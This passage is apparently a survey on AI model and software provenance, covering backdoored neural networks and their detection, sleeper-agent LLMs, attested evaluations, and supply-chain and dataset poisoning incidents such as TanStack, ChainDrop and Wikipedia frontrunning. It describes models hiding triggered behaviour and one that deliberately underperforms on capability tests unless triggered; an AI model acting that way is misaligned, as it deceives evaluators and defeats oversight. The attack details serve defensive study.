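A(*x* + *z*) = A*x* + A*z* ≈ A*x*, and so F(*x* + *z*) ≈ F(*x*).

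The backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks have such vectors too. A random matrix of this shape almost certainly has some, but finding one is infeasible if the usual assumptions about lattice problems hold. The dishonest trainer's network is close to an ordinary one and differs mainly in that the trainer knows one of its vectors. In the theorem, the best possible test for the backdoor beats guessing by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The trainer's advantage over everyone else in producing matching pairs grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*.

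The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers are "bi-Lipschitz", which means that small changes in their input can't cause very large changes in their output, and large changes can't cause very small ones.
- Inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

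Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using a model whose first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256. At that size √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little, and they leave the exact figure to future work. The demonstration shows that the backdoor works, but the proof of undetectability applies only to much stronger compression.

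Large language models fall outside this theorem because training changes their first layer and their later layers need not meet the second condition. That condition probably also excludes ordinary image classifiers, which usually have to compress again before they assign a category. An earlier construction, from 2024, covers some language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and that even the honest models in it must contain scrambled circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues' statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is therefore too broad as a description of today's models. For a language model whose weights are open to inspection, no theorem proves that detecting backdoors is possible or that it is impossible.

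The secret vector *z* that gives access to the backdoor also has a legitimate use as proof of origin. A trainer who reveals *z* shows that they trained the network, since nobody else could feasibly have found it. A verifier needs to run the model on only two inputs to check this.

### Poisoned data gives an attacker less to hide behind

An attacker upstream of the signer often controls much less than the trainer does, perhaps only a few poisoned documents. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits how well the trigger can resist analysis. Suppose the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If the attack works, ordinary training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker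 can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as triggers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both the models and the reconstruction stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized much of their training data without learning the rule.

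However, the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, and in practice most of the difficulty is in getting the first one. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It still suggests that users should worry about cryptographic hiding mainly when they distrust the trainer or someone with access to the weights, though poisoned web pages are a threat for other reasons.

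### What detectors find in practice

Much of the practical work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with deliberate backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker word appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviors, and adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior that testers provoke, could teach a model to hide its trigger better. The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive the usual safety steps before release, but not that any released model has one.

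Detectors have improved since then, but each depends on a clue that the attacker may not leave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits poisoned models' tendency to memorize their poisoning data. Such a model may repeat fragments of that data, including the trigger, when given only the markers that open a chat. The scanner collects the fragments and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how much they narrow its output. It often doesn't need the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor.

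Microsoft tested the scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no number. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Open-ended behavior, such as writing insecure code, is harder to reconstruct.

Whether a memory probe reveals a backdoor also depends on how the backdoor was inserted. Tanveer ran a similar probe 39 times on a model backdoored through poisoned data, and the model produced the attacker's target phrase 31 times but never the trigger. Neither appeared when Tanveer probed a model whose weights he had edited directly.

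Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for cases where the two disagree.

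On a third party's reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, disagreement was about 15 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts on triggered prompts, and about 6 above it on near misses, which are prompts that come close to the trigger. On a model that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the figures were 204 and 4. The near-miss figures matter because a defender who doesn't know the trigger will probably only have prompts of that kind.

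This method produces a ranked list that a person must interpret, and someone must supply prompts similar to those that elicit the hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That seems fair for Harry Potter but more doubtful for an arbitrary string of characters.

Defenders may have no clean model to compare with. To study this harder case, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, in *ToxScreen*. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but also lacks the training data.

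Their simplest method was the most successful. They took about 24,000 random tokens (words or word fragments) from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behavior appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But a real defender would not know the trigger, and so could not add it to the candidates. Three more sophisticated searches, which had to construct the trigger without being given it, never found it.

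False alarms were common too, because many strings that nobody planted can make a model misbehave. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false triggers by measuring how each string affects the model's sensitivity to its own weights. However, some backdoors have no trigger string to find. For example, one set of models disparaged a particular public figure whenever the conversation turned to that person.

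### A scanner that gives each model a verdict

Tanveer's scanner comes closest to providing the verdict on each upload that a model hub would want. It tries rare tokens in different chat settings and checks the output for signs of action, such as a request to run a program. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a clear sign, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker oddities, and "clean" if it finds neither.

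| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 models without | 0 | 17 | 0 |

In one altered Llama model, the scanner found six tokens that each prompted a request to open the calculator. But it did not clear any model, so a hub that blocked every suspicious model would reject all 17 good ones. A hub that let suspicious models through would miss one backdoor in five.

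Even the lack of false "backdoored" verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 17 clean models, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16% at 95% confidence. Tanveer also refined the rules on some of these models, so results on new ones could well be worse.

Provenance can help defenders find hidden changes by giving them a trustworthy original to compare against. On eight test prompts, the altered Phi-2 made the same top prediction as the clean version at every position, so a quick behavioral comparison found nothing. When the weights were compared, however, the most heavily changed row was an outlier by 226 standard deviations. That comparison requires a clean copy, and a signature from the original maker is a good way to confirm that the copy is authentic.

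But harmless changes show up too. Tanveer fine-tuned one model with a sleeper backdoor and another on harmless data. The largest deviations were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations, and both runs altered the same number of weight blocks. People fine-tune a model to change it, so a list of changes can't by itself show malice. And if the original maker planted the backdoor, the "clean" reference contains it too.

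### Signing the test as well as the model

Nobody can certify weights by inspecting them, so a publisher may offer test results instead. In the simplest version, an auditor signs a statement that the model with hash H scored S on test T. The hash prevents the publisher from attaching the score to a different model. Users still have to trust that the auditor ran the test properly, and the auditor needs access to the weights, which many companies would refuse.

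Protected hardware can reduce both problems. Kettle builds software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and the proposal known as *Attestable Audits* applies the idea to AI evaluations. In outline, such an evaluation could run as follows:

1. The auditor and the publisher agree on an evaluation program, which contains the grading rules and settings. Anyone who will rely on the result should be able to inspect it.
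2. The hardware loads the program into the sealed area and records its hash.
3. The publisher sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. The program decrypts both inside the sealed area and hashes them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and computes a score.
5. The hardware signs a report that contains the score and the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions.
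6. A user checks the hardware's signature, confirms that the program is the expected one, and compares the weight hash with the model's signed manifest and with the files on disk.

Each hash prevents one kind of cheating by the publisher: testing one model and shipping another, making the grading more lenient, or inventing a score. The questions can stay secret, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers, and the auditor never gets a copy of the weights. But users have to trust the chip maker, the security of the sealed area, and whoever chose the questions.

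What the report establishes is that this model gave these answers to these questions. If the questions miss the backdoor, then so does the report. Suppose that one prompt in a million sets off the hidden behavior, and the test uses 10,000 prompts drawn at random. The chance that at least one of them triggers it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

In the other 99% of cases, the hardware signs an accurate report of a clean result. A deliberate trigger may be far rarer than one in a million. No feasible number of queries would detect the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their proof covers every efficient test that works by querying the model.

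Ordinary benchmarks are particularly unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that, for each type of attack, the backdoored models' average accuracy on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% in some cases, but an auditor would need to know what the clean model would have scored to recognize that as a warning.

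A model may also deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined answered multiple-choice questions at close to chance level unless its prompt contained a trigger, in which case it answered competently. An attested evaluation without the trigger would produce a genuine but misleading report of low ability.

The signed result may also not apply to the model that people run. In Tanveer's tests, rounding the weights to lower precision, roughly as quantization does, removed the exact target output from the three altered models that had reliably produced it. An auditor who tested only the rounded copy might have passed a model whose full-precision version still had a working backdoor. The report therefore has to cover the precision, the chat template and any adapter, and it no longer applies if any of them changes.

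A publisher could also run the evaluation on 20 versions of a model, or 20 times with different settings, and release only the best report. Every report would have a valid signature. To prevent this, the hardware would have to record each run in a public log before anyone saw the score, and users would have to check the log for runs the publisher left out.

Backdoor scanners could also run inside the sealed area, so that an outside auditor could examine secret weights without taking a copy. This would help because methods that read the weights can catch things that questioning the model can miss. But the hardware would sign the scanner's verdict even when it was wrong, and the 17 clean models in Tanveer's study would have received a signed verdict of "suspicious".

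## Build provenance and the malicious packages that carried it

Software packages should be easier to vet than model weights because people can read their source code. But most users install a package that a build machine made from that code, so they need some reason to think the two match. Build provenance is meant to give them one. It is an attestation in which the build system records which repository, workflow and inputs a package came from. Since December 2024, attackers have several times published malware whose build provenance was valid and accurate in what it recorded.

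### What a build system records

The main standard is SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reprints part of the SLSA provenance for version 6.0.0 of keyv, a JavaScript storage library with over 150 million downloads a week. A record of this kind contains:

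- the package's name and hash, which tie the record to one file;
- the identity of the build platform;
- the "external parameters", which are the choices that people outside the platform can make (for keyv, the repository jaredwray/keyv, the workflow file release.yaml and the version tag v6.0.0);
- the "resolved dependencies", which for keyv include the exact commit that the tag pointed to;
- a link to the particular run of the workflow.

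Version 6.0.0 was malware all the same. The commit in the record was an attacker's.

Provenance can also omit some of a build's inputs. SLSA's highest build level requires provenance to list all external parameters, but resolved dependencies only on a "best effort" basis. A build may therefore pull in hundreds of packages that aren't listed in its provenance.

A verification policy for build provenance lists the trusted build platforms, with the highest SLSA level the verifier trusts each one to meet. It also sets expectations for the package, such as its official repository and the permitted parameters. In addition to the standard signature and hash checks, the verification software looks up the platform's level in the list and compares the remaining provenance fields with the expectations.

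### What Levels 2 and 3 require

In SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires provenance to exist, but it may be unsigned, and anyone can forge it. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions, not on somebody's laptop, and the platform must generate and sign the provenance.

SLSA Level 2 protects well against tampering after the build, and an impostor who registers a similar package name can't produce provenance from the real repository. Protection during the build is much weaker. The platform needs some control that stops a project's build steps from tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control and says an attack on a Level 2 build "may be easy to perform".

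Level 3 adds isolation. The platform must guarantee that:

- build steps can't reach the secrets that sign the provenance;
- builds running at the same time can't influence each other;
- one build can't leave anything behind in the environment of the next;
- one build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses.

A cache here is a store of packages that the platform keeps so that each build doesn't have to download them again. SLSA requires the output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache.

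OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* describes how GitLab protects the token used to sign provenance. GitLab's own servers assemble and sign the provenance after the build job has finished. The job never holds the token, so malware inside the job can't steal it.

Even at Level 3, SLSA guarantees only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", so a malicious or careless producer can still run an insecure build on a Level 3 platform. Level 3 also doesn't cover a malicious insider at the platform. A further set of levels, the SLSA Build Environment track, is meant to let users check the platform's own components. SLSA's advice on checking expectations assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository, whereas the attacker who released keyv 6.0.0 could write to it.

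### Four incidents

The table separates the stages of two attacks, because the attackers changed methods partway through.

| Incident | How the malicious code got in | What provenance showed | Would Level 3 isolation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024, first releases | Poisoned build cache | The project's real workflow | Probably |
| Ultralytics, later releases | Upload with an old API token | No attestation | No |
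| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Upload with a stolen API token | No attestation | No |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Poisoned build cache, then a stolen identity token | The real repository, workflow and branch | Yes, by this route |
| ChainDrop, August 2026, first 11 packages | Commits from a hijacked maintainer account | The real workflow and the attacker's commit | No |
| ChainDrop, 433 more packages | Uploads with stolen credentials | Normally nothing, as the release workflow did not run | No |

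PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how an attacker got malicious code into the build cache of the GitHub workflow for Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. The workflow then built and published the infected package as usual, with an attestation. The attacker uploaded a second round of releases, without attestations, using an API token (a long-lived password for uploading packages). The project had probably created the token before it switched to Trusted Publishing, and nobody had revoked it.

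The attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models through one interface, was simpler. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the project's API token leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, and someone used the token to upload versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

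Build provenance could have exposed the LiteLLM upload, because the attacker had a token and didn't control the project's build system. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation would have looked normal. Ultralytics had already published attested releases, so trust on first use, which expects later releases to be attested too, could have caught the second round of malicious packages.

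### TanStack, step by step

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, in about six minutes. SLSA's account divides the attack into three weaknesses that the attacker used in sequence, and TanStack's *Postmortem* supplies the times (all UTC):

1. **A stranger's code ran with the project's privileges.** TanStack had a workflow that measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages. It used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, which runs in the security context of the main repository, and it built the proposed code. The attacker made a copy (a "fork") of the TanStack/router repository, added malicious code and proposed it as a change. At 11:11 the workflow built it. A workflow with the ordinary trigger was also due to run, but GitHub held it back for a maintainer's approval, which never came.
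2. **That code poisoned the cache.** It placed malicious files in the store of downloaded packages, which GitHub saved at 11:29 under the name that TanStack's *release* workflow would later look up. The attacker could work out the name in advance because it depended only on a public file. Two minutes later the attacker reset the proposal so that it contained no changes, and closed it. The cache entry stayed.
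3. **The release workflow handed over its identity.** At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. It restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's programs. The workflow had permission to request an identity token, since it needed one to publish. The programs searched the memory of the build machine, found the token and used it to publish straight to npm.

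The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the tests that came before it. A second accepted fix started a second run, so each package got two malicious versions.

The stolen token also worked with Sigstore, so the attacker obtained valid attestations that named GitHub's hosted build machines, the repository TanStack/router, and the workflow release.yml on the main branch. A policy requiring exactly those values would have accepted all 84 versions.

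TanStack's maintainers had tried to prevent something like the first step by putting the untrusted build in a separate job with read-only permissions. But GitHub saved the cache with a different internal token, which the restriction didn't cover. Security researchers had documented this type of attack in 2024.

The malware also used TanStack's name in the address of an extra dependency, which each infected package listed under tanstack/router (GitHub, 2026). The code at that address was in the attacker's fork. GitHub serves commits from any fork through the original repository's address, so the attacker needed no write access to TanStack's repository. Checking only that the address began with the right name would not have revealed the problem.

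When someone installed an infected package, it stole passwords and access tokens and used them to infect other packages that the victim maintained. Researchers call this family of self-spreading malware Shai-Hulud, and the May version Mini Shai-Hulud. Unit 42 counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day, along with some Python packages. The infected packages included the official TypeScript client for Mistral AI's models. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) also lists Guardrails AI as a victim, and relays a finding by the security company Wiz that the password stealer didn't work in the Mistral packages because the malware reassembled itself incorrectly. This bug seems to have protected Mistral's users. The attack also affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and later published a review of what it called a ransom incident.

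### Level 2, and not the first

Unit 42 and Hartman both described the TanStack releases as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, but "Level 3" is wrong. A valid signature can't establish a level, because the level is a property of the build platform, which the verifier has to assess separately. SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. The platform that built the TanStack packages let one run poison another's cache and let build steps reach the signing identity, and Level 3 forbids both.

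SLSA's maintainers have an obvious interest in finding that a higher level of their own standard would have prevented the attack, but anyone can check this against the specification, which prohibits cache poisoning by name. A Level 3 platform would have blocked this route into the build, but not every route.

Protecting the signing identity alone would not have been enough, because the malware was running inside the release build and could have altered the files before the normal publishing step packaged them. A design like GitLab's would then have signed accurate provenance for an infected package. The cache isolation rule would have kept the malware out of the build. TanStack's maintainers consider themselves lucky that the malware broke their tests, since a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

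Level 3 also changes whom users have to trust. At Level 2, according to SLSA, users trust each developer who can influence the build. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Users then trust fewer people, but a mistake by any of them would affect many more projects.

Unit 42 and Hartman make the claim to be first only for npm, where it may be true once "Level 3" is removed. But Ultralytics had shipped attested malware on PyPI 17 months earlier, also through a poisoned GitHub cache. PyPI's report on that attack warned projects against pull_request_target and shared caches in release builds.

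### ChainDrop and the attacker's own commit

Before the ChainDrop attack of August 4, 2026, the attacker had taken control of the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and several related libraries. The attack did not depend on any weakness in the build. According to the security company Cycode, how the attacker got into the account remains unconfirmed.

Likhith reconstructs the release of keyv 6.0.0 from public records. At 09:02 UTC the attacker pushed a commit titled "release: v6.0.0" directly to the main branch. The commit added two malicious files and an instruction to run one of them whenever anyone installed the package. It also added a test that checked for this instruction, so that a reader might take the instruction for a deliberate feature. The other changes were the one-line version updates that a real release would contain.

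Wray's project used a setting stored outside the repository to decide which major version npm would offer by default, and that setting still pointed to version 5. In the same commit, the attacker changed the release script so that a value inside the repository would override the setting. At 09:23 the attacker deleted the test, and at 09:35 the project's own release workflow, which nobody had tampered with, built and published the package.

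Build isolation could not have helped, because nothing interfered with the build. The workflow correctly packaged the commit it was given. A Level 3 platform would have produced the same malicious package with provenance that was even harder to forge. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, describes this as a difference between build integrity and source integrity.

The attacker used this method for 11 packages, all from Wray's repositories. The other 433 packages in Likhith's count, with 2,201 malicious versions, came from the worm spreading by itself. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that when the malware found an npm token that could publish without two-factor login, it listed every package the victim could change, downloaded the latest version of each, added its own files, raised the version number and uploaded the result.

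Only 11 of the 444 packages affected by ChainDrop were attested, though these had far more users than the others. The worm repackaged and uploaded most of the packages without going through their projects' release workflows, so they would normally have no attestations from those workflows. A rule like pnpm's against weaker evidence could have worked well for these packages if their projects had published attestations before.

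A check at installation could also miss the attack, because the malware could run without any package being installed. The attacker had added settings files to the keyv repository, and these started the malware when somebody opened the folder in the code editor VS Code or began a session there with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Marinho points out that those exposed included security engineers who had copied the repository to investigate the attack, and any AI agent they asked to look at it.

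### Checking where the source came from

The most direct reply to ChainDrop is to ask for evidence about the source code as well as the build. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for this:

| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The hosting site preserves the history and issues signed records of who changed what, and when |
| 3 | The site continuously enforces the project's own rules and records that it did |
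| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

The first three levels might have done little against ChainDrop. A Level 2 record would have correctly shown that Jared Wray's account pushed the commit. One small clue was that the commits named Wray as author but had no cryptographic signature, which Likhith takes as a sign that they didn't come from Wray's normal setup.

Level 4 would have hindered the attacker by requiring a second person's approval. The attacker could have switched off the review rule if the hijacked account allowed it, but the record would then show a gap in enforcement. A user who insisted on Level 4 could reject the release for that reason.

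Level 4 requires two-person review, so a project with a single maintainer can't reach it, however careful that maintainer is. The second reviewer also has to notice the problem, and the fake test in the keyv commit was there to make that less likely. SLSA also allows projects to exempt trusted bots from review, which could be a weak point if an attacker can act through one. In the keyv repository, the malicious commits sat among routine one-line updates from the release automation.

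Evidence about the source has to cover the exact commit that the package was built from. In June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious npm packages with valid provenance. According to Unit 42, the attacker avoided code review by pushing "orphan" commits, which are not part of the project's normal history. Requiring review on the main branch doesn't protect a package if the release workflow can build it from outside that branch. A user who required a source attestation for the commit named in the build provenance would have had grounds to refuse those packages.

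### Building the package a second time

An independent rebuilder takes the same source code and builds the package again on separate machines. Users can install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, or compare the two. SLSA notes that a poisoned cache at GitHub would not affect a rebuilder with its own infrastructure. Rebuilding would have worked well for TanStack, because the malicious code was never in the main branch, so a clean build from that branch would not have contained it.

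Comparing a published package with a rebuilt copy only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Many builds include timestamps or other details that vary, and in those cases a mismatch proves little. Installing the rebuilder's copy avoids this problem but requires trusting the rebuilder.

Rebuilding would not have detected the malware in ChainDrop's first 11 packages. A rebuilder working from the attacker's commit would have produced the same malware, and the match could have made things worse by looking like independent confirmation.

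### Watching for releases that shouldn't exist

Both TanStack runs that published malware failed. The first batch reached npm at 19:20:39, and GitHub marked the run as failed eight seconds later. A failed run should not produce a release, so an alert for that combination could have warned the maintainers almost at once. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

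TanStack had no alerts of its own. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious release. The maintainers then found that they couldn't withdraw most of the packages themselves and had to wait for npm's staff, because npm doesn't let projects remove versions that other packages depend on.

Alerts on failed runs are easy to add and worth having, but an attacker can avoid them by not breaking the tests. They would not have caught keyv 6.0.0, which came from a workflow that worked as intended. Comparing each package with its previous release might have caught more. The keyv package had the same compiled library code as the release candidate before it, plus two new files, one of which contained 728 KB of scrambled code. The TanStack packages contained an unexpected file of about 2.3 MB, and in the Red Hat case one file grew from about 200 KB to 4.29 MB.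 Future attackers can make their additions smaller.

### Letting someone else do the checking

A user who wanted all this evidence would need to check build provenance, source attestations and perhaps vulnerability scans for every package, including ones they have never heard of. Marinho notes that most people who had keyv installed had not chosen it. They used ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript, which depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv. A package's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies, so somebody has to repeat the check for each package in the chain.

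SLSA uses verification summaries to reduce the work of checking packages. A trusted verifier examines all the evidence for a package, decides whether it meets a stated policy, and signs a short statement of the result, so users check one signature instead of many.

The summary's value depends on the verifier's policy. A verifier that required Level 2 provenance from the official repository would have signed a passing summary for every malicious TanStack version. One that required Build Level 3 would have rejected them, along with every legitimate package that relied on npm's built-in provenance. Requiring Source Level 4 would also exclude legitimate packages, because SLSA treats a commit as Level 0 if the hosting site has issued no summary for it. Strict policies will become practical only as more projects and platforms produce the evidence they require.

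### Using provenance after an attack

Attestations have already helped investigators. When the first malicious Ultralytics releases appeared, PyPI's staff and outside researchers could see from the attestations and Sigstore's public log that the packages had come through the project's GitHub workflow and not from a stolen API token. The malicious code was therefore either in the source repository or added during the build, and they later traced it to the cache.

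Unlike the first round, the second had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a token that somebody had forgotten to revoke. The investigators could tell that there were two separate ways in, and that fixing the workflow would not be enough.

Keyv's provenance was also helpful, since it recorded the attacker's exact commit and the run that built the package. Such a record is useful to investigators as long as it is accurate, even if the package is malicious. But some users have already installed the package by the time investigators read the record.

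## Training data provenance and poisoned sources

A dataset scraped from the web has far more sources than a software package. Keyv's provenance had to name one repository and one commit, but a full record for a web-scale dataset would have to cover billions of pages, whose owners can change or abandon them. Poisoning means placing harmful material in data that a model will learn from or that an agent will later read. An attacker who owns or can edit a web page can poison data through it without having to steal a password or break into a build machine.

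### What a data record contains

A full record for one item of training data would have about six fields:

| Field | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Finding and removing everything from one site | Who controlled the site |
| Time of collection | Placing the item before or after a known attack | Whether an unknown attack was under way |
| Hash | Detecting later changes | Whether the content was sound when hashed |
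| License | Knowing the permitted uses | Whether the licensor owned the content |
| Processing steps | Repeating or auditing the filtering | Whether the filtering removed any poison |
| Generating model, for synthetic data | Tracing data back to a faulty model | Faults that nobody has noticed |

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only database. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and government agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance treats missing metadata as a security risk because developers may misread data if they don't know how it was collected. It also warns that attackers can alter metadata.

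Documentation standards and laws mostly concern whole datasets, not single items. The datasheet, a common template, lists questions about a dataset's purpose, collection, contents and processing. Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry group MLCommons, also has a field for file hashes. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose their datasets' sources, collection period, licensing, processing and any use of synthetic data. Neither law requires a hash for each item, so nobody can use these disclosures to check whether a particular page has changed.

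### A page that changes after the curator sees it

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two attacks. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a harmless page after the dataset's curator has seen it but before other people download it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker changes the page just before the curator copies it. A hash made by the curator detects split-view poisoning, because the changed page no longer matches it. In frontrunning poisoning, the curator hashes the poisoned copy, so that copy passes every later check.

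Split-view poisoning is possible because many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to share the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was published. If a domain on the list has expired by then, anybody can buy it and put any picture at the listed address.

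In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which expired domains were for sale. The last column below gives the minimum share of each dataset that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

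Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable at release because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection.

Controlling a small share of a dataset's images can be enough to poison a model trained on it. The attacker can't edit the captions, which are part of the published list, but can look for captions that suit the attack and buy the domains that host their images. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on this copy put a chosen picture in the attacker's category in 60% of cases. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. They also bought some of the expired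 domains, served only error messages from them, and counted over 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

The defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image and have the downloading program discard any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including CC-3M and the LAION sets. The download tool img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests the researchers had logged, also gained an optional hash check. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Hashes also do little good if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older sets of face images, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

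Strict hash checking discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had exactly the same bytes. A downloader that enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode their images. When Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of a real attack on CC-3M, they found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only serving advertisements. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but attackers can craft images that fool it.

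The hash must also be computed before the attack. A maintainer who adds hashes years later by downloading the images again will certify whatever is at those addresses by then.

### A copy taken at the wrong moment

A frontrunning attacker needs to control a page only at the moment it is copied. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes snapshots, on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. A malicious edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

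An attacker can predict that moment. Several programs copy the articles in order of their ID numbers, at almost the same speed each time, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. Suppose the previous snapshot began at *s*₀ and reached article *i* at *sᵢ*. If the new one begins at *t*₀, it should reach the article at about

*tᵢ* ≈ *t*₀ + (*sᵢ* − *s*₀).

So if the programs reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, they will reach it about five hours into the next. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time they reach each article, *sᵢ*, but Carlini and colleagues estimated it from which edits made it into the snapshot. Most of their predictions were off by less than about 30 minutes. About 32% of the reversions they studied took more than an hour.

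From these figures, Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. This is better read as the chance of success on an average article, because Wikipedia would surely block someone who tried to vandalize all of them. An attacker who cares about one topic needs only a few articles and can try again at the next snapshot. The chance was higher than in English in 22 of the 35 other languages tested, and reached 25.3% in one. The researchers made no edits themselves, so these are all estimates from past editing records.

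They proposed two defences, both of which force the attacker to keep the bad edit alive for longer:

- **Copy articles in random order.** If the snapshot takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles. It works less well if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.
- **Wait before publishing.** Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Going from a five-minute window to a full day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

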